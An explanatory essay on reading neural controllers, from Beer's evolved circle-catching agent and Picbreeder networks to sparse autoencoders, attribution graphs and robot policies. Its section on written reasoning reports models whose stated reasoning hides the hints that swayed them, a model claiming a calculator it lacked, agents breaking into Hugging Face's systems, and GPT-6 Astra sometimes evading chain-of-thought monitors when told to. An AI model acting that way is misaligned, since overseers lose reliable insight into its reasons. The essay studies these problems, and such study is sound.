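A simulated controller has no unknown physical effects, because the investigator can look up every number in it. Randall Beer, then at Case Western Reserve University, used one to study how a network, body and surroundings together produce a behaviour. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) analyses a simulated robot, or agent, that evolved to catch falling circles and avoid falling diamonds.

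The agent can move only left and right, and it has seven distance sensors that point upwards in a narrow fan. One object at a time, either a circle or a diamond, falls straight down at a constant speed. The agent and the circles are 30 units wide, and the diamonds are about 42. The evolutionary algorithm rewarded agents for being directly below the circles and far from the diamonds when the objects landed.

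The controller has 14 neurons: seven that receive the sensor readings, five interneurons in the middle and two that drive the motors. It is a *continuous-time recurrent neural network*. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel in loops, and "continuous-time" means that the neurons change smoothly instead of in separate steps. Each neuron obeys this equation:

τᵢ (dsᵢ/dt) = −sᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(gⱼ(sⱼ + θⱼ)) + Iᵢ

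| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| sᵢ | The state of neuron i, a number that changes over time |
| dsᵢ/dt | How fast that state is changing |
| τᵢ | The time constant, which is larger in a neuron that responds more slowly |
| wⱼᵢ | The strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i |
| θⱼ | The bias, which makes neuron j easier or harder to activate |
| gⱼ | The gain, which makes neuron j respond more or less sharply |
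| σ(x) | The function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 |
| Σⱼ | An instruction to add up the contributions of all the neurons j |
| Iᵢ | The input from outside the network, such as a sensor reading |

Each neuron's state depends on what happened earlier as well as on its current input, unlike that of a unit in a simple network. Suppose a neuron has no incoming connections, its state is 0, and it starts to receive a constant input of 1. Its state reaches 0.63 after one time constant and 0.95 after three. If the input changes before then, the neuron is still partly responding to the old one. This lag was essential to the agent's behaviour.

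Beer ran the evolution 14 times with small variations, and seven of the runs produced agents that scored above 90%. He studied the best agent in detail. It scored 99.83% on the 24 trials used during evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 new ones with random starting positions. The agent first roughly centered the object in its view, then scanned it by moving back and forth beneath it. With a circle, the scans became smaller until the agent settled below it. With a diamond, the agent paused during the second scan and then moved away.

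### The features that made a difference

Beer tested the agent as a psychologist might test an animal. A circle fits inside a diamond of this size, so the diamond differs only by its corners, three of which the agent can see. He removed those three in every combination. A corner on either side was enough to make the agent move away, but the one pointing down at it made almost no difference. Further tests with lines, wedges and ellipses confirmed that the agent responded mainly to width. It caught most objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided most wider ones.

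The one exception was that the agent caught many objects about 40 units wide, although it avoided slightly narrower and slightly wider ones. It had never encountered objects of that width during evolution, so the mistake had not lowered its fitness, just like the mistakes in the untested rows of the corridor robot's table.

Beer also tried to find the moment at which the agent decided whether to catch an object. He swapped circles for diamonds, and diamonds for circles, at different points in the fall. If the agent had already decided, the swap should not have changed its behavior. But the agent could be committed to catching at one moment, uncommitted shortly afterwards and committed again later. Its decision became stable only when it had almost finished carrying it out. A trace of this agent would therefore contain no single step at which it chose to catch the circle.

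### Explaining the motion as a whole

To explain these results, Beer treated the network, the body and the falling object as a single system. Its state at any moment is given by 16 numbers: the states of the 14 neurons and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Nobody can picture a path through 16 dimensions, so he tried plotting different combinations of these numbers. The clearest plot used the object's two coordinates and the output of interneuron 9.

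In this picture, the 24 trials formed two bundles of paths, one for objects that started on the left and one for objects on the right. The bundles wound around each other as the agent scanned. For a circle, they crossed three times and merged at what would have been the fourth crossing, when the agent stopped underneath the object. For somewhat wider objects, the bundles crossed earlier, missed the place where they could merge, and separated. The agent then avoided the object.

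The picture also explained the odd exception at a width of about 40 units, where the agent caught the object because the bundles merged at the third crossing instead. Beer reasoned that with still wider objects the bundles should merge at the second crossing and then at the first, producing two more ranges of mistaken catches. He tested diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both ranges, which nobody had noticed before. One ran from about 48 to 54 units, and the other began at about 59.

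Beer next asked why the bundles had this shape. He fixed an object at one position in the agent's view, let the network settle, and noted the agent's resulting speed and direction. He repeated this for every position and got a map with three main kinds of region, in which the agent moved towards the object, moved away from it or stood still.

During a normal trial the network never has time to settle, because both the agent and the object are moving. The agent scans back and forth because the lag in its neurons carries it past the middle each time, and it has to turn back. When Beer reduced the lag by making the interneurons faster, the agent became much worse at telling the shapes apart. For a circle, the scans die down in the region where the agent stands still. A diamond is wider, so the avoidance regions are larger and take effect while the diamond is still higher up, pushing the agent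 away before the scans die down.

Beer used this account to estimate where the extra mistakes would begin. The top of the central region, in which the agent stands still, rises in proportion to the object's width. Its height is m × w/2, where w is the width and m is the slope of one of the sensor rays. Beer measured how far below the top the bundles crossed when the agent began to catch circles, then calculated the widths at which the other three crossings would be equally far below it. These estimates were fairly accurate.

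### What the neurons contributed

Beer turned to the individual neurons only after that. He could explain some of their contributions quite precisely. When an object fills the middle of the agent's view, the agent stands still under it because the sensors there inhibit the interneurons more than they excite them. Interneuron 9 produces most of the scans in one direction. In the last scan before a catch, interneuron 12 becomes active and cuts interneuron 9 off early.

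Beer therefore predicted that if he disabled the connection from interneuron 12 to interneuron 9 just as the last scan reached the middle, the agent would continue past the circle and avoid it. The agent did this when he ran the test. The timing mattered as much as the choice of connection, because his prediction was about what the connection contributed at that moment.

In another test, Beer removed interneuron 10. The agent remained almost as good at avoiding diamonds, but its score for catching circles fell from about 95% to 89%. According to Beer, interneuron 10 has a small but crucial effect at one point in the behaviour. He found no circle detectors or corner detectors anywhere in the network, so the lower score does not mean that interneuron 10 detects circles. He also found no combination of interneurons that stood for the object's width, even though the behaviour depended on it.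 The interneurons were active at several times during both kinds of trial, and the effect of their activity depended on what the rest of the system was doing.

Beer concluded that the difference between circles and diamonds emerges over time as the agent moves, the object falls and the sensor readings change in response to both, and that the network alone does not "know" it. He admitted that studying one agent cannot show how far the result applies to others, even those evolved for the same task. Researchers had already compared many networks evolved for walking, but had not yet done so for this task.

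### Studying the controller together with its surroundings

Later studies give more reasons not to examine a controller in isolation. *Levels of Coupling in Dyadic Interaction* (2020) describes pairs of simulated agents that evolved to produce varied activity in their own networks. With constant input, a network could settle into only one state, so somebody who studied it alone would expect rather dull behaviour. But when two agents interact, each keeps changing the other's input, so the settling point keeps moving and the networks remain active. In an earlier version of the experiment, agents that had evolved together showed less complex activity and behaviour when their partner was an unresponsive "ghost".

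In *The Dynamics of Associative Learning*, Phattanasri et al. evolved networks of Beer's type that could learn associations even though their connection weights never changed. Whatever a network had learned was in the changing states of its neurons, so an investigator who compared only the weights before and after learning would find no difference and could wrongly conclude that it had learned nothing.

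The same problem affects research on agents that learn to navigate. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) points out that studies of neural networks often trace a one-way path from the input through the network to the output. When an agent moves, its output also changes its next input, so a recording of its route may not show whether the network is driving the behaviour or only reacting to patterns in the surroundings. To address this, the researchers track the states of the network and the environment together.

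*The Dynamics of Social Interaction Among Evolved Model Agents* (Merritt, Severino and Izquierdo, 2023) also bears on Beer's worry about relying on a single agent. It studies simulated agents that have to find and stay with each other, and identifies 26 evolved networks that performed consistently well, including in situations they had not met during evolution. *Bifurcation analysis*, which finds the points where a gradual change in one quantity produces a different kind of behaviour, showed that the agents keep an interaction going through states that never settle. The paper also tests agents with partners whose networks differ from their own, which helps to show whether a result depends on one particular pair.

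Researchers can do some of this work before they have an agent to inspect. *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) is part of a long-term effort to map what networks of this kind can do across all settings of their weights and biases. An investigator could use this map to find where an evolved network lies and what kinds of behaviour similar settings produce.

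Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, apply the same approach to a much simpler controller, in a model of a child on a swing. The child can raise or lower their weight, and a single equation represents the nervous system:

du/dt = φ(A tanh(ρv) − u)

Here u is the force the nervous system applies, v is how fast the child's weight is moving along the swing, and A is how strongly the nervous system responds to that movement. The constants φ and ρ set how fast it reacts and how sensitive it is, and the tanh function keeps its response within limits.

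With a small A, the swing comes to rest. With a larger A, it moves regularly back and forth, and with a very large A, it moves chaotically and goes over the top. Earlier researchers had observed these three behaviours, and Pak and colleagues worked out how each changes into the next. Regular swinging begins at a *Hopf bifurcation*, a point at which a system that used to come to rest starts to oscillate. Chaos develops through *period doubling*, in which the swing needs two cycles to repeat its motion, then four, then eight, and so on.

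They then replaced the single quantity u with activity spread along a line of nerve tissue, so that signals took time to travel. The more the activity spread out, the larger A had to be before the child could swing. Different parts of the tissue could change at different times, which made exact transition points harder to find, so the researchers looked at the frequencies of the swing's motion instead.

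### Two senses of understanding

Engineers usually say they understand a machine when they can point to each part and say what it does. This is called *functional decomposition*. It works well for most machines that people have designed, but an evolved controller may not have parts with separate jobs. The tone circuit could still be divided into three parts with fairly distinct roles, although the division came from the analysts. Beer's agent could not be divided into a part that recognises shapes and another that decides what to do about them.

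The second kind of understanding is the ability to answer a precise question about what the machine will do. Researchers did this in three cases without needing a list of the machine's parts and their functions. Thompson and Layzell could explain why their circuit was unlikely to become erratic after years of use, without knowing how it registered the length of a pulse. Beer could predict which wide diamonds his agent would wrongly catch, and Pak and colleagues could find the point at which the swing would start to move.

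A technician investigating the hospital robot may need only this second kind of understanding. To find out whether the robot will stop in a corridor with a shinier floor, they could gradually increase the reflections in a simulation until it begins to stop, and the hospital could then measure whether the floor is that reflective. The technician would not learn which weight to change to fix the fault, or anything about conditions they had not thought to test. For example, the reset in the tone circuit reassures an engineer about one kind of failure, but they would still have to test the circuit again before installing it somewhere cold.

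A precise answer can also take a lot of work. Beer's paper on a network of 14 neurons is 35 pages long, and he had to find a combination of the 16 quantities that made the two bundles visible.

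## Reading a large trained network and the reasons it states

Some newer robots use a *vision-language-action model* as their controller, a neural network that receives camera images and an instruction in words and outputs commands that move the robot. The largest one that Grant, Zhao and Wang tested in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) has 7 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Reading all the weights at one per second would take more than 220 years.

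Engineers set these weights by *gradient descent*, a form of training that repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. They choose the training examples and the measure of error, but not the strategies the network learns. In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says these strategies "arrive inscrutable" to the developers.

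Most methods for investigating large networks come from research on language models, which are trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text. An investigator can look for a language model's reasons in the activity of its neurons and in the reasoning it writes out.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Trying to understand a large trained network by finding out what each neuron responds to usually fails, because a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think the main cause is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so cannot give each concept its own neuron.

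Suppose a small part of the corridor robot's network has two neurons but must represent three things: an obstacle, a person and a shiny floor. Training might give each concept its own direction, which is a fixed pattern of activity across both neurons:

obstacle = (1, 0)
person = (−0.5, 0.87)
shiny floor = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next part of the network can measure how strongly a concept is present. It multiplies each neuron's activity by the matching number in the concept's pattern, adds the products and treats a negative total as zero. If only a person is present, the reading for "person" is (−0.5 × −0.5) + (0.87 × 0.87), or about 1. The total for "obstacle" is −0.5, so its reading is zero.

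| What is present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Obstacle reading | Person reading | Shiny floor reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shiny floor | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Obstacle and person | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 helps represent all three concepts, and "person" is spread over both neurons. A technician who knew only that neuron 1 was at −0.5 could not tell whether that value indicated a person or a shiny floor.

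The arrangement works well only if the concepts rarely occur together. When an obstacle and a person are both present, each registers at half strength. When all three concepts are present, the patterns cancel out and the network registers nothing.

In a real network, the investigator has to discover the directions and cannot infer them from the network's behaviour. *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can have nearly identical outputs but very different internal activity.

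### Finding the concepts and tracing their connections

The usual tool for finding the directions is a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild the first one's activity from a long list of directions, using only a few at a time. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, give the quantity that its training tries to make small:

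loss = (squared difference between original and rebuilt activity) + λ × (sum of the strengths of the directions used)

The first term rewards accuracy, and the second rewards using few directions. A larger λ leaves fewer directions active. Researchers call these directions *features* and label each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most. They then trace which features strengthen or weaken which others. Finally, they intervene, as Thompson did by clamping cells, to check that the features affect the behaviour.

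In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied a related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. They built an imitation of the model in which 30 million features replaced many of its neurons. For each prompt, they drew an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how the active features contributed to one another and to the answer. They removed the minor connections and grouped similar features by hand.

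The model correctly completed one prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A more direct connection from Dallas to Austin operated at the same time.

Because the graph described the imitation, the researchers tested the graph's account on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

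Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and even in these the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. A technician investigating a particular failure would have to study the prompt that caused it, even if the method worked poorly on that prompt.

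Part of the trouble was that the graphs did not explain the model's *attention*, which carries information from one word to another. A graph could show what the model did with a piece of information but not why it selected that piece. A later post on Anthropic's research site, the Transformer Circuits Thread, adds attention to the graphs and reports that this confirmed some earlier guesses.

### How a model added 36 and 59

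Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. To label the features involved, they measured each one's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The graph then showed two calculations running in parallel:

| Path | What the features represent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate size | A number near 36 plus a number near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
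| Last digit | A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

The two paths together give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The second path works like a memorised addition table for single digits.

When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer. But when the researchers traced the answer in this conversation, they found the same features as before, not the method in the reply.

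The researchers attribute the mismatch to how the model learned. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to add through a separate process. Its explanation is therefore plausible but doesn't describe how it actually adds. Someone relying on that explanation to investigate a wrong answer might look for a failed carry when the error was in the model's estimate of the sum's size.

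The features for 6 and 9 were also active in text that was not an arithmetic problem. When completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 falls 36 years after 1959, and the model had in effect added 36 to 59. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" features with "9 plus 9" features, the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had labelled these features using only arithmetic problems would not have expected to find them active in a list of references.

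### Reading out unspoken words

People have to label the features of an attribution graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a method that produces words directly. They call it the *Jacobian lens*. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and the lens measures how a small change in one layer's activity would change the activity of the last layer, now or later in the text. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

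J = average of (change in the last layer ÷ change in this layer)

Each layer's activity consists of many numbers, so J is a table of such ratios. The researchers multiply a layer's activity by J and then apply the model's own final step, which scores every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the activity tends to make the model produce sooner or later.

As Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", and the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that needed a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

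In another example, Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers, the same order in which a person would work them out. A trace like this is almost as readable as one from a rule-based controller.

The lens can also show a word that has no effect on the behaviour being studied. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model changed its answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens had shown "Spanish" during both tasks, so an investigator could not have told which task depended on that word without intervening.

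The lens also misses much of the model's activity. The directions it finds never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity. Readings from the first third of the layers were mostly meaningless, and the basic method covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express as a single unit. When the researchers suppressed the strongest directions the lens found, the model could still classify text and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions with an unstated step. The lens may reveal little about a robot's movements if they resemble the tasks the model could still do.

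Anthropic's researchers ran these experiments on the company's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an independent explanation of the method, reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download.

### Looking inside robot controllers

A researcher can change a feature in a language model and see the effect in the next word. A robot's outputs are movements, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) points out that researchers therefore have to judge an intervention by letting the robot run.

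Grant and colleagues ran more than 420,000 trials, mostly in simulation, to find out whether robot controllers represent the task or repeat a path they learned in training. They begin with a controller that puts a tin of soup into a basket when told to, but drops the soup on the floor if somebody moves the basket five centimetres to the left.

Researchers recorded a controller's inner activity while it performed one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and at every step replaced the activity in the part that generates movements with the recorded activity. A controller called π0.5 followed the path of the recorded task in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though its camera showed the new scene. In two other controllers, the movements resembled the recorded task only 52.1% and 57.0% of the time, so the result depends on how engineers connect the parts.

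In a similar test on a physical arm, the researchers moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position. It picked up the wrong block if one was there and otherwise closed its hand on nothing.

A replay is partly to be expected, because the overwriting also erases much of what that part of the controller had computed about the new scene. But if the recorded activity had represented something like "pick up the soup", the robot might have looked for the soup in its new position. The activity seems instead to specify places in the robot's workspace, which would help explain why a small displacement makes the robot fail completely.

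Ahmed and colleagues' system, MIND, is meant to explain individual failures. When a robot's gripper closes before it reaches a bowl, an observer cannot tell whether the controller misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. MIND looks for features that match a fixed list of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". In one recorded failure, the "closing next" feature became active while the "near the bowl" feature stayed inactive. Both should have been active if the controller had misjudged the position, so MIND attributed the failure to closing too early.

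The researchers kept a feature's name only if it also fitted attempts they had not used to choose the name. They also tested features that stand for a coming action by clamping them. For 12 of 14 kinds of movement, clamping one feature made the robot move in the named way in at least 92% of steps, compared with no more than 25% before clamping. In π0.5, the named features detected failures about as well as the controller's full activity did, with half as many false alarms.

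MIND's failure alarm is a weighted sum of feature measurements, so it can report exactly how much each feature contributed to the alarm. This may differ from how much the feature contributed to the failure. The list of concepts is also fixed in advance, so MIND could not identify a shiny floor as the problem if nobody had included reflections in the list.

Researchers disagree about how many meaningful features these controllers contain. Swann and colleagues found that at most one feature in ten was general, while the rest responded to a few particular scenes or episodes. Ahmed and colleagues blame the method, which averaged the activity for a whole camera frame before looking for features. Grant and colleagues' results partly support this explanation. When they averaged π0.5's activity over the parts of a planned movement and ran the robot on what their autoencoder rebuilt from the average,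 the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. But the same kind of averaging made little difference in the controller SmolVLA.

### Written reasoning as a trace

Many language models write out reasoning steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A robot that plans with such a model might write "the corridor is blocked, so I will wait", and a technician could read this as easily as the log of the corridor robot's four rules.

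The rule logged by the corridor robot is the rule that turned its wheels. A language model's written step, however, is an output that becomes part of its next input. The step can influence the answer, but so can anything else in the prompt and any unwritten calculation in the model's layers.

Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence that the written reasoning helps the model reach its answer. Suppressing the directions found by the lens reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it answered directly. They think the model had written down intermediate results that it would otherwise have had to hold in its internal activity.

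Lindsey and colleagues compared written reasoning with attribution graphs in three cases. In one, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its text implied. In another, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. The researchers could not rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

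In the third case, a person told the model that the final answer, five times the same cosine, was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model's reasoning led to those instead. In the square-root problem, the model reached the correct answer whatever they suggested. Suggesting different answers requires no access to the network's internals, so a technician could try this test on any model that accepts a prompt.

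### Whether models mention the hints they use

Researchers have turned this idea into a standard experiment. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. A model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. The researchers ask it again, adding a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". They choose C at random from the options the model did not pick the first time.
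3. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to C.
4. They check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

Anthropic researchers used hints in this way in 2025 to test Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason in writing. According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the models often left out what had influenced their answers, mentioning some kinds of hint in as few as 25% of cases.

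Newer results suggest that it matters a great deal which text an investigator reads. Many models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* reports that 87.5% of the working texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a wider gap for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, which acknowledged hints in 93% of its working texts and none of its answers. A hospital that saved only the robot's final messages would lose most of this evidence.

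These figures come from keyword searches, a crude method. *Lie to Me* also compared two ways of judging whether a text acknowledged a hint. The overall rate of acknowledgement was 69.7% with a language model as judge and 82.6% with a combination of text matching and another model. For hints that invited the model to agree with the user, the two methods differed by 43 percentage points. The paper's finding that models are less open about social pressure than about hints that involve breaking a rule may therefore depend partly on the method used.

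*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* makes the more basic objection that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The written steps may have helped produce the answer even if they leave out what prompted them, just as MYCIN displayed the rule it had used but not the medical reason for it. The steps can also mention a hint that had no influence. The objection is a good reason not to call every omission a false explanation. But in these experiments the hint apparently changed the answer, so a technician who asks why the model chose C instead of B still needs to know about it.

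### When the reasoning becomes harder to monitor

A model's stated reasoning can be the best evidence available even when it is incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the company Hugging Face's systems. Peter Wildeford of the think tank AI Policy Network told Kahn (*Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...*, 2026) that reading the agents' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened. OpenAI has also said that monitoring this text helped it reduce misbehaviour, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Software can search the text for warning signs while a model is working, and a warning can be useful even if the text omits other things.

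A 2025 paper co-written by OpenAI researchers called this source of information valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded.

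OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade the monitors. In its other tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier model to break safety and security restrictions. The company still takes the trend seriously and concludes that it needs ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

Astra's design caused a separate dispute. Kahn reports that part of the model uses *recurrent depth*, in which a block of layers processes its own output several times before the model writes anything. This saves computing power, but the repeated passes leave no text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several colleagues replied that they had limited the technique so that the reasoning would remain legible. Several outside experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further. Investigators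 could still record the activity of the repeated passes, but they would have to find the concepts in it without written steps as a guide.

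## Whether the search method decides how readable a network is

Evolution and gradient descent can both produce networks that are hard to read. To find out which makes networks harder to read, researchers need an evolved network and a trained one that behave identically, because otherwise any internal differences might come from differences in their tasks. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with networks that draw pictures. The evolved networks were far easier to follow, but people had bred them without a fixed target, which may matter more than the use of evolution.

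### Breeding pictures

The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website that ran from 2008 until about 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the software mutated them to produce the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture they liked, and others could continue breeding from it. Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues rebuilt the site with AI models in place of the visitors (*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, 2026). For comparison, they used the recorded ancestry of 9,758 pictures that people had published.

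A separate small network draws each picture. Picbreeder evolved these networks with a version of NEAT, so they started small and grew. The network receives the position of one pixel and outputs the colour of that pixel:

(x, y, d) → (hue, saturation, brightness)

Here x and y are the pixel's coordinates and d is its distance from the centre. The software runs the network once for every pixel to produce the picture.

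This makes the networks unusually easy to inspect. A researcher can record one neuron's output at every pixel and display the results as another picture. At 256 by 256 pixels, that picture covers all 65,536 inputs the neuron will receive. A robot controller with 20 sensors has too many possible inputs for a complete picture of this kind.

Some of the neurons also compute functions that make regular patterns easy to produce. A neuron that applies a bell-shaped curve to x gives the same output at 0.4 and −0.4, so its pattern is the same on the left and the right. Any neuron that receives input only from this one will also produce a symmetrical pattern.

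### Two networks that draw the same skull

One of the pictures that visitors bred was a skull. Kumar and colleagues made a trained counterpart in three steps:

1. They rearranged the evolved network into regular layers without changing what it computed. Gradient descent had failed to learn the skull on the original, irregular wiring in all three attempts.
2. They kept the layered architecture but replaced the weights with random ones.
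3. They used gradient descent for 100,000 steps to reduce the difference between the new network's picture and the skull.

The two skulls looked the same. The researchers then displayed the pattern of every neuron in both networks.

The evolved network contained only 24 distinct patterns. Left-right symmetry appeared in an early layer and continued through the later ones, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network contained many more patterns, including fine, irregular ones that looked little like a skull. Symmetry appeared only in its output, not in any of its 12 inner layers.

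Kumar and colleagues also varied one weight at a time to see how it affected the picture. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in meaningless ways and almost always broke its symmetry.

The same contrast appeared with a butterfly and an apple. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem around the top of the apple. In the trained version, changing one weight altered both the apple's size and its stem.

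### Fractured and entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues say the trained networks have a *fractured entangled representation*. "Fractured" means the network handles a single idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, separately in several places. "Entangled" means features that should be independent affect one another. In the opposite arrangement, a *unified factored representation*, the network represents each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent features separate. Kumar and colleagues compare this to well-organised software, in which programmers write each function once instead of copying it into many files.

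A small example shows why this matters to a technician. Suppose the corridor robot should pass obstacles faster the further they are from its path. Let x be an obstacle's sideways distance in metres, negative on the left and positive on the right. The speed in metres per second should equal |x|, which is x without its sign. Two networks could compute this:

Unified: speed = k × (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)), with k = 1

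Fractured: speed = a × max(0, x) + b × max(0, −x), with a = 1 and b = 1

Both networks give the same speed for every obstacle. To halve the speed in the first network, the technician changes k to 0.5. In the second, changing a to 0.5 slows the robot only for obstacles on the right. If a also affected when the robot went to recharge, the network would be entangled as well. The problem is easy to see in a formula with two weights, but in a network with thousands, a technician might not know that b existed.

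### Whether the trained network is only hard to see into

A trained network often spreads a concept over several neurons, so showing each neuron separately might make an orderly network look disorderly. Kumar and colleagues tested this in two ways, first using principal component analysis, which describes a layer's activity by the combinations of neurons that vary most. The resulting pictures were slightly more orderly but still far less orderly than those of the evolved network.

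They then changed groups of weights together in random directions, so that the test did not depend on treating each neuron as a separate unit. The evolved skull still changed in recognisable ways and kept its symmetry, while the trained one still became distorted.

These tests make it unlikely that the trained network is orderly but viewed from the wrong angle. They provide less evidence about superposition, because neither is designed to find overlapping concepts, as a sparse autoencoder is.

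The researchers also had to choose which weight changes to show in the paper, and they tried to present both networks at their best while keeping the examples representative. They published the complete set online, so readers can check the selection, although deciding whether a change is "meaningful" still takes some judgement.

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tried to automate that judgement. They changed each non-zero weight a little and asked an AI model that can interpret images whether the result still showed a skull, butterfly or apple:

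score = weights that passed ÷ all non-zero weights

This score also has a weakness, because a weight that did nothing would pass. A high score therefore shows that a network tolerates small changes, but it doesn't show that a person can understand the network.

The work by Do and colleagues is valuable partly because they are a separate group, while the other studies have overlapping authors. Kenneth Stanley helped create NEAT and Picbreeder and co-wrote the skull comparison and two of the follow-ups. Akarsh Kumar also worked on the reconstruction of Picbreeder. However, Do and colleagues used the same three pictures for their main tests.

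Ordinary training again produced disorderly networks, but architecture also made a difference. When researchers kept the evolved network's wiring, randomised its other weights and retrained it, some of the inner patterns became symmetrical. In another experiment, they repeatedly removed neurons that nearly duplicated others and retrained what was left. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and made its patterns clearer. Three standard methods of shrinking a network to the same size scored zero on all three pictures, so having few connections was not enough to make the patterns clear.

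The number of layers also affected the score, which peaked at a particular depth for each picture. Do and colleagues then trained one network to draw all three pictures, and the orderly patterns disappeared even though they removed duplicate neurons in the same way. This is discouraging for robotics, because most useful robots have to do more than one thing.

### What Picbreeder's visitors selected

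The skull comparison changed the goal as well as the search method. Gradient descent had to reproduce one particular picture, whereas Picbreeder's visitors chose whatever interested them. The skull's ancestors were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and some of them looked like faces first. The later networks inherited these regularities. The trained network was optimized towards the skull from the start and never passed through such stages.

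The visitors also indirectly favoured networks in which small changes had attractive results. They never saw the networks, but chose from pictures that the software had made by mutating the parent networks. If changing any weight ruined a network's picture, most of its offspring would be ugly, and visitors would probably abandon it. Lehman and Stanley (2026) give a similar explanation in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*.

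Picbreeder had therefore been selecting for much the same quality that Kumar and colleagues tested when they changed individual weights. The difference they found between the networks is real, but nothing in the trained network's training rewarded that quality, so it would be surprising if it had done equally well.

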